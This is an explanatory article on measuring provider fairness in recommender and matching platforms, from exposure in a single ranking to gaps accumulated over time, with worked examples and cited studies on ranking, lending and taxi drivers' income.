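# Measuring Fairness in Recommender Systems at One Moment and Over Time

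## What a recommender system distributes, and to which groups

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Streaming services use recommenders to suggest songs and films, online shops to suggest products, and job sites to suggest candidates to employers. For a long time engineers judged these systems mainly by how well they served users. But recommendations also affect artists, sellers, hosts, drivers and applicants, whom researchers call providers, and a place near the top of the list can decide how much a provider earns. Research on fairness in recommendation studies how a system divides its benefits among providers, and whether some groups get less than others. The answer can depend on the period measured, since a group may do badly in one list but well over a year of lists, or the reverse.

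### From scores to a ranked list

Most recommenders predict how likely a user is to respond to each item and then sort the items by that prediction. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write the prediction as a score s(u, i, c), which depends on the user u, the item i and the context c, such as the time of day. Matrix factorisation is a long-established way to compute this score. The model learns a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, for every user and every item from past interactions. It then multiplies the user's list and the item's list pairwise and adds up the results. For example, with two numbers per list, a user with (0.9, 0.2) gets a score of 0.74 for a film with (0.8, 0.1) and 0.27 for a film with (0.1, 0.9), so the first film ranks higher. Large platforms now use neural networks to produce the numbers, but still compare users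 with items in much the same way.

According to the documentation in xAI's *x-algorithm*, the For You feed on the social network X, for example, collects posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with each post, and ranks the posts by a weighted combination of those probabilities. The model learns what is relevant from the user's own likes, replies and shares, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported when the company released the code in January 2026.

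### Position bias and exposure

Users look at the top of a list far more than at the bottom, whatever the items are. Researchers call this position bias, and *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines it for each position as the fraction of users who examine the item there. Eye tracking measures it directly, and experimenters can also estimate it by swapping items between positions and seeing how the clicks change.

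An item's exposure is the position bias of its place in the ranking. Few researchers have measurements of position bias for the platform they study, so most use a standard curve that gives the item at rank k a weight of 1/log2(k + 1). In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) took this curve from discounted cumulative gain, a common measure of ranking quality. *What's in a Query* (2025) notes that several earlier works use the curve.

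Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, describe a gig-work platform that ranks four workers for an employer. With the logarithmic weight, their list looks like this:

| Rank | Worker | Group | Estimated relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Blue | 0.92 | 1/log2(2) = 1.00 |
| 2 | B | Blue | 0.91 | 1/log2(3) = 0.63 |
| 3 | C | Red | 0.90 | 1/log2(4) = 0.50 |
| 4 | D | Red | 0.89 | 1/log2(5) = 0.43 |

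Average exposure is 0.82 for the blue workers and 0.47 for the red workers. A difference of about 2 percent in estimated relevance has led to a 43 percent difference in exposure. Patro and colleagues use a steeper curve, in which exposure halves at every rank, and with it the red group gets 75 percent less exposure than the blue group. The size of an exposure gap therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of curve.

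When an item's rank varies from one list to the next, its exposure is an average, found by multiplying each rank's weight by the probability that the item lands there and adding the results. If worker D came first half the time and last half the time, D's exposure would be 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.43, or about 0.72. Some measures of exposure leave out rank. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, 2021) counts only the share of users who receive an item, so an item that reaches two users in a hundred has an exposure of 2 percent.

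The standard curve matches people's behaviour rather poorly on streaming services, which show carousels (stacked rows of thumbnails that users swipe sideways). Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, analysed recordings of 87 people choosing films on 2,375 screens, each with ten rows in random order. Participants looked at the first film of the top row on 2,157 screens and at the first film of the sixth row on 1,363. The sixth row therefore got 63 percent of the top row's attention, whereas the logarithmic weight, with rows treated as ranks, would give it 36 percent. Attention also peaked again at the top right instead of fading smoothly from the top left, and after a swipe it was strongest on the right-hand side.

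### Providers and users, groups and individuals

Fairness to providers concerns how a system distributes exposure and its consequences, while fairness to users concerns whether everyone gets recommendations of similar quality. *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017) separated the two and added a third class of systems, which need to be fair to both sides. A bank that recommends only its own credit offers needs to be fair only to its customers, because there are no other providers, whereas a music service has both listeners and artists to consider. The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that the large majority of studies deal with only one side.

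On either side, one can compare groups or individuals. *Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines group fairness as treating a protected group the same way as an advantaged one, and individual fairness as treating similar individuals similarly. The groups are often defined by traits that discrimination law recognises, such as sex, race or age, but Singh and Joachims also apply group fairness to news sources and manufacturers.

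Equal group averages can hide large differences between people. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) asked language models to recommend films to 620 users from the MovieLens rating data. They measured how evenly recommendation quality was distributed with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one person gets everything. For the most accurate model, the index was 0.130 between twelve groups defined by gender, age and occupation, and 0.705 across individual users. Averaging explains part of this difference. Only 38 percent of users had even one successful suggestion among their ten, so most individual scores were zero, and group averages smooth out those zeros. The users who scored zero still received useless lists, even if their group's average was good.

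Whether fairness to individuals guarantees fairness to groups depends on the definition of fairness. Li and colleagues say it does not, because a system can treat similar people alike within each group and still serve one whole group better. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, use a stricter definition, which requires every individual to receive attention in the same proportion to relevance. They say that meeting this requirement also guarantees fairness to groups. Each group's total attention is then in the same proportion to its total relevance.

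### Three standards for a fair share

Even when a system's groups are known and their exposure can be measured, assessing fairness requires a standard for how much each group should get. The literature offers three main standards. Equal exposure gives every group the same visibility. Exposure in proportion to merit gives each group visibility according to its merit, which usually means its estimated relevance. Equal impact requires the same results for every group, measured in clicks, sales or income.

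The three can give opposite results. Suppose again that a list has four items, where the two in group 1 each have relevance 0.6 and the two in group 2 each have relevance 0.4. We assume that an item's expected clicks equal its exposure times its relevance.

| Rule | Exposure, group 1 / group 2 | Clicks, group 1 / group 2 | Expected clicks per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 64% / 36% | 72% / 28% | 1.35 |
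| Exposure in proportion to merit | 60% / 40% | 69% / 31% | 1.33 |
| Equal exposure | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 1.28 |
| Equal impact | 40% / 60% | 50% / 50% | 1.23 |

Group 2 deserves less exposure than group 1 under the merit standard and more under the impact standard. The last column shows the loss to users, which reaches 9 percent of clicks under equal impact. No fixed order of the four items splits exposure evenly. The closest order puts one group's items first and last, which gives that group 56 percent of the exposure, so the system has to vary the order from list to list to achieve an even split.

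The case for equal exposure is strongest where nobody trusts the relevance scores. Biega and colleagues recommend it when a ranking may be biased and no one can confidently correct the bias, and for lists that don't answer a query, such as the candidates on an election website. The objection to equal exposure is that it ignores relevance. Singh and Joachims give the example of a job site that ranks three men just above three women, whose relevance is on average 0.03 lower. The women get about 45 percent less exposure when calculated with the paper's own weights, though its text gives 30 percent. Equalising exposure lowers the quality of this ranking by less than half a percent. But the rule would require the same ranking even if the women's relevance were close to zero, and about every second place would then go to someone hardly any employer wanted.

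Proportionality to merit avoids that result, but it requires trusting the estimate of merit. In the example of the four gig workers, Patro and colleagues stipulate that all four are equally suitable and that biased historical data produced the differences in score. Singh and Joachims concede that the gap of 0.03 on their job site could come from 3 percent of employers being prejudiced. A system that allots exposure in proportion to such scores reproduces the prejudice, though it no longer magnifies it.

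Equal impact is closest to what providers care about, but it is the hardest to achieve because exposure does not turn into income at the same rate for everyone. Patro and colleagues imagine two employers who each see a list of three workers, ranked so that the red and blue groups have the same total exposure. One employer ignores the blue worker at the top and treats the two red workers below as if they were ranked first and second. The red group's effective exposure is then 1.5, and the blue group's is 0.4.

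The formula for clicks is doubtful too. Kang and colleagues found that participants who looked at the second film of a row clicked on it 3.9 percent of the time in the top row and 1.3 percent in the sixth. The films were in random order, so they should have been equally appealing in both rows on average. But all participants saw the same 30 screens, so chance differences in where films were placed may explain some of the gap. If the effect is real, a high position raises clicks even among people who have already noticed the item.

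Papers use the same terms differently. Singh and Joachims use "disparate impact" for a rule that clicks should be proportional to merit, which is weaker than equal clicks; in the table above, it amounts to equal exposure. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) calls the label misleading because the legal concept concerns departures from parity and a click rate already reflects relevance. To compare groups, Singh and Joachims average exposure over each group's items, while De Pasquale and colleagues add it up. If one group has 90 songs and another has 10, equal totals give songs in the smaller group nine times as much exposure on average.

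### The feedback loop

The scores so far have been fixed, but on a real platform they change, because the system learns from behaviour that its own rankings have shaped. Suppose two songs are equally good, and each gets a click from half the listeners who notice it. Song A happens to be ranked first, so 1,000 listeners notice it and 500 click. Song B is ranked second, so 631 notice it and about 315 click. A recommender that scores songs by raw clicks now rates A higher and ranks it first again. After ten such rounds, A has 5,000 clicks and B has about 3,150, even though the songs are equally good.

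Patro and colleagues call this compounding popularity. Dividing clicks by exposure would correct the estimate in this example, but it would not settle who should rank first. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even a perfect score leaves exposure unequal, because attention is scarce and only one item can be at the top.

Researchers use two mathematical models to follow such loops over many rounds. A Markov chain describes something that moves at random among a set of states, with the chances of each move depending only on the present state. For instance, an obscure song might have a 10 percent chance each month of becoming popular, and a popular song a 20 percent chance of becoming obscure again.

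A Markov decision process adds a decision-maker, who observes the state at each step and picks an action. The action brings a reward and changes the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and researchers look for the policy with the greatest total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. De Pasquale and colleagues set up a simple version without randomness, in which the state is the share of active users in each group and the policy sets each group's exposure.

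### From one ranking to many

Early fairness rules for rankings applied to a single list. A typical rule, as Singh and Joachims describe it, required a protected group to hold at least a set share of the top places, however far down the list one counted. From about 2017, researchers began to consider the different sides of a platform, and then more than one list. In 2018, two teams independently concluded that a single ranking is not enough to judge fairness. Two equally relevant items cannot share a rank, so any single ranking puts one of them at a disadvantage.

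Singh and Joachims responded by judging a probability distribution over rankings, which must be fair on average even if a particular ranking is lopsided. Biega and colleagues judged a series of rankings and required accumulated attention to match accumulated relevance. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, then used distributions over rankings to evaluate ranking systems in general.

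Patro and colleagues found in 2022 that most of the literature still defined fairness for one ranking, or added up separate rankings as if none affected the next. *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation* (2025) sorts the field into static methods, which typically treat recommendation as a single event, and dynamic ones. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly distinguish "instantaneous fairness" from "fairness over time". Fairness measures divide in the same way. An instantaneous measure uses the outcomes of one step, which can be a single recommendation or a cycle of serving all users and recording their responses. A cumulative measure adds up or averages outcomes over many steps.

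## Computing the gap between groups at one step and over many steps

Instantaneous and cumulative measures both start from the difference between two groups' outcomes at one step. Suppose that at step t the items of group A receive an average exposure of a_t and the items of group B an average of b_t. The gap is then d_t = a_t − b_t, which is positive when group A is ahead. Clicks or income can take the place of exposure without changing the arithmetic. An instantaneous measure reports d_t, or its size without the sign, written |d_t|. There are five common ways to combine the gaps from many steps:

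| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | S_T = d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T | Group A's total lead after T steps |
| Running average | S_T / T | Its average lead per step so far |
| Windowed average | (S_t − S_(t−w)) / w | Its average lead over the latest w steps |
| Discounted sum | d_1 + γd_2 + γ²d_3 + …, with γ between 0 and 1 | Its total lead, with later steps counting for less |
| Long-run value | Limit of S_T / T as T grows | Its average lead over an endless run |

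The running sum and the running average need different thresholds. If the average exposure of group A's items exceeds that of group B's by 0.01 at every step, the running average stays at 0.01, but the running sum reaches 10 after 1,000 steps. A's items have then received an average of 10 more units of exposure than B's, equal to ten showings in first place.

The long-run gap doesn't depend on any finite stretch of steps, so it can be zero even if the first thousand steps all favoured one group. In the lending simulations of *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), policies aimed at long-run fairness eventually gave two groups similar chances of getting a loan, but there was a large difference during the first 20 steps. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) presents a model in which two groups are equal on average in the long run, but chance repeatedly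 makes them unequal for a while. When analysts model a platform as a Markov chain, they can calculate the long-run gap from the share of time the chain spends in each state.

A total over a fixed number of steps has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out everything that comes later. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that an algorithm can act fairly through the last step included in the total and then act with bias.

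### When fairness at every step carries over to the total

Gaps in opposite directions cancel when one adds them up. For any series of gaps, therefore,

|d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T| ≤ |d_1| + |d_2| + … + |d_T|.

The two sides are equal when all the gaps have the same sign, and otherwise the left side is smaller. If every gap is zero, the total is zero. If no gap is larger than 0.05, the running average cannot be larger than 0.05. So as long as the groups keep the same members and the measure is a simple difference, a platform that is fair at every step is also fair over time.

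The reverse does not hold. Suppose each group has one item, and the two items alternate between first place, which has an exposure of 1, and second place, which has an exposure of 0.631. The size of the gap is then 0.369 at every step, but its sign changes each time.

| Step | In first place | Gap | Running sum | Running average | Two-step window | Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
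| 1 | A | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.369 | – | 0.369 |
| 2 | B | −0.369 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 |
| 3 | A | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.123 | 0 | 0.336 |
| 4 | B | −0.369 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.067 |

At each step, the group in second place gets 63 percent of the other group's exposure. But the running sum of the gap returns to zero after every even step, and the long-run value is zero. The discounted sum approaches 0.194 because group A went first and the earliest steps count most. Two-step windows are always balanced, but a three-step window always leaves one group ahead by an average of 0.123.

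### Equal totals and unequal waiting

A running sum of zero does not show how long a group waited for its share. If group A were in first place for 50 steps and group B for the next 50, the sum would also end at zero, but A would be 18.45 ahead after the first 50 steps.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two plans for shipping 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. The first plan sends country A 20,000 doses a month for two months, then does the same for country B. The second sends each country 10,000 doses every month. Each country gets 40,000 doses in total under either plan. But under the first plan, A's lead over B at the end of each month is 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 0 doses, an average of 20,000. The second plan keeps the lead at zero throughout.

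Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four options for when to judge fairness: only at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, or after particular events, such as the delivery of each million doses. An analyst who uses several checkpoints must then combine the results, for example by taking the average or the worst. It helps to keep the sign of each gap until then because, as Alamdari and colleagues note, reducing each checkpoint to a single fairness score makes it hard to tell which side was behind and to let opposite gaps balance out.

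Research on repeated games has produced measures of turn-taking itself. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, take perfect alternation as their reference, meaning that each of n players wins exactly once in any n consecutive rounds. Their six measures slide a window of n rounds along the record, score each window from 0 to 1 and average the scores. When every round has a single winner, the strictest measure scores a window by the share of players who won exactly once in it. Here is that measure for two groups competing for first place over eight steps:

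| Order of first places | Final running sum | Largest lead on the way | Turn-taking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B | 0 | 0.369 | 1.00 |
| A B B A A B B A | 0 | 0.369 | 0.57 |
| A A A A B B B B | 0 | 1.476 | 0.14 |

In the middle row, checking after every second step would show perfect balance each time. The sliding window also covers pairs whose two steps fall under different checks, such as B B, so it detects the uneven pattern.

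Papadopoulos and colleagues tested their measures on a game in which simple learning programs compete for one prize per round, and players who reach it together get much less than a sole winner. With five players, the lowest total payoff was 96 percent of the highest, which looks almost perfectly fair. But the programs scored only about 0.06 on the main turn-taking measure, which also penalises ties, while players acting at random scored 0.24. The usual ratio of lowest to highest total payoff also excludes any player who gets nothing, so shutting a player out does not lower it.

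Comparing results with random play is useful for recommenders too, because groups that appear in random order tend to end up with nearly equal totals. In the two-player game, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that random play, without any coordination, gave the player with fewer wins 97 percent as many as the other. The turn-taking measures suit a few groups or providers sharing a top position better than a catalogue of millions, where a window with one turn for each would be impractically long.

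### When every step is proportional and the total is not

When the gap between groups is measured as a difference, the gap over many steps is the sum of the gaps at each step. The merit standard instead compares ratios of exposure to merit, which can be equal at every step but unequal overall. Suppose group A has 9 units of merit at step 1 and 1 at step 2, while group B has 1 and then 9. The platform gives both groups 1 unit of exposure per unit of merit at step 1 but only 0.1 at step 2, perhaps because far fewer people visit.

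| | Merit, A / B | Exposure, A / B | Exposure per unit of merit, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 9 / 1 | 9 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Step 2 | 1 / 9 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Total | 10 / 10 | 9.1 / 1.9 | 0.91 / 0.19 |

Exposure is exactly proportional to merit at each step, and the groups have the same total merit, yet group A gets almost five times as much exposure.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses when one combines the parts. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) explains the paradox with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, yet women had the higher acceptance rate in all but two of the departments shown. Men and women had applied to different departments. The steps in the example above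 correspond to the departments here.

The groups' overall ratios differ because their merit is distributed differently across the steps. A group's overall ratio is the average of its ratios at each step, weighted by the share of its merit at that step. Group A has nine tenths of its merit at the step where the ratio is 1 and one tenth at the step where it is 0.1, so its overall ratio is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. Group B has the opposite split, so its overall ratio is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that the paradox is impossible when both groups have the same weights. Ratios that are equal at each step would also be equal overall if exposure per unit of merit stayed the same from step to step.

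The paradox appeared in a loan simulation run with Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a tool for simulating the long-term effects of automated decisions. At each step, the lender approved equal shares of the two groups' creditworthy applicants, but over the whole simulation the shares were unequal.

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) calculates how large the discrepancy can get for yes-or-no decisions. Over two periods of T decisions each, two groups can have equal acceptance rates within each period and still differ by 1 − 2/T overall. With 100 decisions per period, that is 98 percentage points. For instance, one member of group A and 99 of group B might apply in a period when the system rejects everyone, followed by 99 of group A and one of group B in a period when it accepts everyone.

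Cano and colleagues also proved that either of two conditions prevents this. If both groups have the same number of applicants in every period, any limit on the gap within periods also holds for the total. If instead each group's acceptance rate stays between the same two bounds in every period, its overall rate does too, so the overall gap cannot exceed the distance between the bounds. The same reasoning applies to exposure. If a platform gave every group between 0.4 and 0.5 units of exposure per unit of merit at each step, the overall gap could not exceed 0.1, however merit changed.

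Large discrepancies were uncommon in experiments by Cano and colleagues, who simulated ten periods of 50 decisions using data on income, recidivism, credit and bank marketing. A program overrode some decisions to keep each period fair. The groups never had equal numbers in every period, but the gap in overall acceptance rates stayed within the limit in 96 percent of cases. However, the applicants came from the same population throughout, so the mix of groups varied only by chance. This variation could be much larger on a platform where estimated relevance rises and falls with past exposure.

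Whether group B is treated unfairly in the merit example depends on how much exposure it deserves. If it deserves its share of the exposure available at each step, the difference between its deserved and actual exposure is zero at both steps. If it deserves exposure in proportion to its merit over the whole period, it should have received 5.5 of the 11 units instead of 1.9.

### Averaging ratios or dividing totals

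An analyst can divide exposure by merit at each step and average the results, or add up exposure and merit over all steps and then divide. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) call these approaches "ratio-before-aggregation" and "ratio-after-aggregation" in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*. They illustrate the difference with a bank that receives loan applications from a blue group and a red group. At the first step, the bank rejects its only blue applicant and all 100 red ones. At the next, it approves all 100 blue applicants and the only red one. The groups' approval rates are equal at each step, so the average gap is zero, even though the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and only 1 of 101 red ones overall.

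Now suppose that the bank gives its one red approval to somebody at the first step instead.

| | Average of the step gaps | Gap in overall approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Red approval at the second step | 0 | 98 points |
| Red approval at the first step | 49.5 points | 98 points |

Red applicants as a group are no worse off, but the average of the step gaps has jumped. A bank trying to minimise that average would favour a red applicant at the second step, who is the only one there, over any of the hundred at the first. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination. They propose dividing each group's total benefit by its total demand and comparing the results. For a recommender, this could be total exposure divided by total merit.

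Averaging the ratio between two groups' exposure over many steps can also make each group appear to be ahead of the other. When groups A and B take turns in first place, B's exposure divided by A's alternates between 0.631 and 1.585. The average is 1.108, so B appears to be 11 percent ahead. A's exposure divided by B's has the same average, so A also appears to be 11 percent ahead. Dividing one group's total exposure by the other's gives 1 in either direction. The demographic parity ratio, which always divides the worse-off group's outcome by the better-off group's, averages 0.631 over the steps but is 1 when computed from the totals.

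Dividing totals also has drawbacks. Busy steps dominate the result, so unfair treatment at a quiet step barely changes it. The denominator may also depend on how the system has treated the group. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers the ratio of benefit to demand but not the demand itself. In a recommender, merit takes the place of demand, and if the feedback loop lowers a group's estimated relevance along with its exposure, the ratio can still look fair.

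Dividing totals is better for a claim about what providers received over a period. The average of step ratios describes how evenly the platform treated the groups in a typical step. Researchers use both. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, list methods that equalise groups' total expected rewards, methods that add up the unfairness of each step, and the ratio that Xu and colleagues propose. They conclude that the tension between fairness at each step and cumulative fairness needs more study.

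### What group totals can hide

Group totals, like group averages, can hide large differences between members. *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation* (Mansoury and Mobasher, 2023) gives an example with five rounds of recommendations. Two groups share four places almost equally in each round, but most of the total exposure goes to just four items. A second algorithm gives the groups the same shares in each round but spreads the exposure almost evenly over the items. Mansoury and Mobasher then tested this contrast by simulation.

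The Gini index can change over many rounds even when the gap between groups does not. Suppose there are eight items, four in each group, and each round has four equally visible places. If the platform always shows the same two items from each group, the index is 0.5 in every round and 0.5 overall. If it alternates between the two halves of each group, the index is still 0.5 in every round, but the overall index is 0 after two rounds. In both cases, the gap between the groups is zero in every round and overall.

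Totals can also be misleading when group membership changes, as it does with labels such as "new artist" or "less popular item". Suppose artist X is always in first place and artist Y in second, but they swap labels after every step. The gap between the labels then alternates between 0.369 and −0.369, so after 100 steps it adds up to zero, even though X's total lead over Y is 36.9.

The opposite error occurs if X and Y take turns in first place and the label "popular" always goes to the artist in that place. The popular group is then 36.9 ahead after 100 steps, although the two artists have received the same exposure. In both cases, the gap between the labeled groups is correct, but it doesn't match the gap between the artists. Analysts can avoid both errors by fixing each provider's label at the start of the period and also keeping totals for each provider.

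### Faults in measures for individual items

An analyst measuring fairness between individual items needs to choose the measure carefully. In *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023) examined eight measures that compare items' exposure without considering relevance. They found five kinds of fault, and every measure had at least one.

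| Fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Non-realisability | No possible set of recommendations reaches the best or worst score on the scale |
| Quantity-insensitivity | A measure counts only whether an item appears, so one showing is worth as much as a thousand |
| Undefinedness | Entropy uses the logarithm of each item's share of recommendations, which does not exist for items with a share of zero |
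| Always fair | A measure gives the best score to any recommendations if there are too few places |
| Dependence on item representation | A measure compares only items that a model represents as similar, so its score depends on the model |

Some of these faults depend on the number of rounds. Suppose a platform has 5,000 items and recommends ten to each of 100 users, which makes 1,000 places per round. If all places are weighted equally, the lowest (fairest) Gini index it can reach in one round is 0.8, when it shows 1,000 different items once each. Over five rounds it could show every item once and reach 0, so 0.8 would then be a poor result.

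The "fraction of satisfied items" has the reverse problem. This measure counts an item as satisfied if the item gets at least an equal share of the places, rounded down to a whole number. With 1,000 places for 5,000 items, the equal share is 0.2, which rounds down to zero, so every item is satisfied whatever the platform recommends. An item can first fail the requirement after five rounds, when the equal share reaches one place.

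Rampisela and colleagues corrected some of the faults by redefining the measures, but found that others had no solution. Rampisela (2025) adds in the doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that it is often unknown which recommendations would produce the fairest or least fair score. Before interpreting a value, analysts should therefore work out the best and worst scores possible with the same number of items, places and rounds.

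### A procedure for measuring both

An analyst who wants instantaneous and cumulative results from the same records can proceed in this order:

1. Choose the groups, the outcome and the standard of fairness before looking at the results, so that the findings do not influence the choice.
2. For every step, log each item's provider and group, its position in each user's list, its estimated relevance at the time, and any clicks or income. Keep the old relevance estimates when the system updates them, because the merit standard needs the values that were in force.
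3. Add up exposure and merit for each group and each provider at every step, and keep running totals. Subtracting one running total from another gives the total for any window.
4. Calculate the signed gap at each step, its running sum and its running average. Then divide the size of the running sum by the sum of the gaps' sizes. The result is 1 if the same group was always ahead and 0 if the gaps cancelled completely.
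5. For ratios, divide the totals, and report the average of the step ratios separately. If the two disagree, check whether the groups' merit was concentrated at different steps.
6. Calculate the Gini index for individual providers in each group, both per step and for the running totals.
7. Repeat the calculation with the items in random order, to see what gaps and turn-taking scores chance alone would produce.
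8. Report the total together with the worst window, meaning the stretch of a given length with the largest average gap.

The worst window matters because averaging over a long record can hide a bad period. Suppose a platform treats two groups equally for 950 steps and then puts group A first for 50. The average gap is 0.018 over all 1,000 steps, which looks negligible, but 0.369 over the last 50. The larger gap is the one that affects a provider who depends on this month's income. Whether later gains could make up for it is an ethical question that cannot be settled by computing the gap over the whole record.

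*FairSense* (2025), a method for simulating the long-term fairness of machine-learning software, likewise measures both the average and the maximum rise in unfairness above its starting level over a run. Developers can also use it to measure how often a run breaks the fairness limit in a given time, or how quickly the system becomes biased.

The worst-case gap is larger for shorter windows, partly by chance. When two groups take turns, the worst one-step window has a gap of 0.369, while the worst two-step window has a gap of zero. It is therefore best to choose the window length in advance and report results for a few other lengths alongside it.

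## Choosing the period over which fairness is owed

An analyst can calculate a gap for any period, but the formulas don't show which period matters. Suppose a driver earns nothing in March and twice the average in April. Over the two months the driver receives a full share, but may have been unable to pay March's rent. People may accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the platform treated the driver fairly, because they have different views on how long it is reasonable to make someone wait.

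### Why totals matter

The main argument for a long period is that equally deserving providers can take turns over time, whereas a single ranking always puts one of them ahead. Similarly, two equally close drivers can't both carry the same passenger. Providers also depend on their total earnings, and a single good or bad placement barely changes what an artist or a driver earns in a year.

Chakraborty, Biega and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to companies such as Uber and Airbnb in *Fair Sharing for Sharing Economy Platforms*. They start with a platform that gives each customer the most relevant available provider. The top providers get a new job as soon as they finish the last one, so others may get no work, even if their ratings are only slightly lower. Taking turns in a fixed order would prevent that, but it ignores what customers need. For example, a passenger who asked for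 an SUV could be sent a hatchback because it was that driver's turn.

Chakraborty and colleagues compare what each provider has earned with what the provider deserved. Every time a customer makes a request, each available provider's deserved benefit grows by the value of the job multiplied by the provider's relevance to that customer. A platform is fair if, over time, actual benefits are proportional to deserved ones. Suppose three rides pay $10 each. Driver A has a relevance of 1 for all of them, and driver B, who is farther away, has 0.5. A deserves $30 and B deserves $15. Sending the closest driver every time gives A $30 and B nothing. If A gets two rides and B gets one, each driver earns two thirds of the deserved amount.

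The platform can reach that split by giving each driver a priority of 1 minus the ratio of actual to deserved benefit. After A has taken the first two rides, A's priority is 1 − 20/20 = 0 and B's is 1 − 0/10 = 1. This counts in B's favour for the third ride, though the platform still has to weigh priority against relevance. The method comes from computing, where similar rules divide a processor's time or a network's capacity among competing tasks.

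A driver's claim to work grows the longer they wait while logged in, and Chakraborty and colleagues say that this rules out starvation, their term for providers going without work. But their definition sets no deadline for the platform to meet that claim, so "over time" could mean a week or ten years. *Almost Envy-free Repeated Matching in Two-sided Markets* (2020) sets a standard of fairness for cumulative allocations over an infinite time horizon.

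### An experiment with drivers' income

Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, tested the idea on a month of 2016 records from a taxi app in a large Asian city, covering 1,462 drivers and 231,268 rides. The company sent each passenger the nearest free taxi, and on average only about a fifth of the available capacity was in use, so drivers competed for scarce work. The less successful half of the drivers earned 28 percent of all income, while the top fifth earned 40 percent and the bottom tenth almost nothing. Inequality fell during the first week, as more drivers got a first job, and then rose for the rest of the month.

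Sühr and colleagues divided the month into 90-second rounds and replayed the same requests under different rules. They counted a driver's gain from a ride as the length of the trip minus the distance to the pick-up point. They measured inequality with the generalised entropy index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount.

| Rule | Total gain of all drivers | Inequality of drivers' totals | Inequality of gain per active hour | Median distance from taxi to passenger |
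|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest driver | 1.69 million km | 0.137 | 0.083 | 1.02 km |
| Driver with the lowest total chooses first | −41% | 0.001 | 0.066 | 3.93 km |
| Driver with the lowest hourly gain chooses first | −42% | 0.042 | 0.003 | 3.94 km |
| Optimise equality of totals | +0.3% | 0.119 | 0.078 | 1.06 km |
| Optimise equality of hourly gain | −3% | 0.369 | 0.453 | 1.33 km |
| Optimise hourly equality and passengers' waits together | +1% | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.98 km |

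Letting the worst-off driver choose first made drivers' total incomes almost perfectly equal within a month. But drivers lost 41 percent of their gains because they travelled much farther to pick people up, and passengers waited longer. The more hours a driver worked, the less they earned per hour. Sühr and colleagues concluded that a platform should even out hourly income instead.

The milder rule in the fourth row reduced inequality by 13 percent without lowering drivers' total gain. Sühr and colleagues warn against expecting this elsewhere, since drivers in their data happened to end up closer to later passengers. The fifth rule failed badly because it compared every driver with the highest hourly gain anyone had reached, and this benchmark stayed the same even after the driver who set it went offline. The program then favoured people with few hours because their averages were easiest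 to raise, and drivers who had been active for more than about nine days earned close to nothing per hour.

This paper's argument for a long period is that a driver who falls short one day can make it up later in the week or month. The experiment tracked running totals and did not report each week's income separately, so it does not show how often that happened. One result suggests that some drivers never caught up. Under the rules that optimised equality of totals, drivers had longer pick-ups in the first rounds and recovered the loss later, so those who went offline early did the longer pick-ups without recovering the loss. The simulation also fixed the duration of rides and did not let drivers refuse a distant passenger.

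### When compensation comes too late

Measuring fairness over a long period assumes that people can wait for a shortfall to be made up. Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, cite a 2022 Eurostat survey in which almost a quarter of people who worked through platforms earned more than 75 percent of their income that way. These workers have little other income to cover a bad month.

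One reason Sühr and colleagues give for equal incomes also counts against measuring fairness over long periods. They appeal to diminishing returns: an extra $100 matters more to a driver with $500 than to one with $5,000. It also matters more to the same driver in a poor month than in a rich one. Earning $2,000 in each of two months is therefore better than earning nothing in the first and $4,000 in the second, unless the driver has savings or can borrow cheaply.

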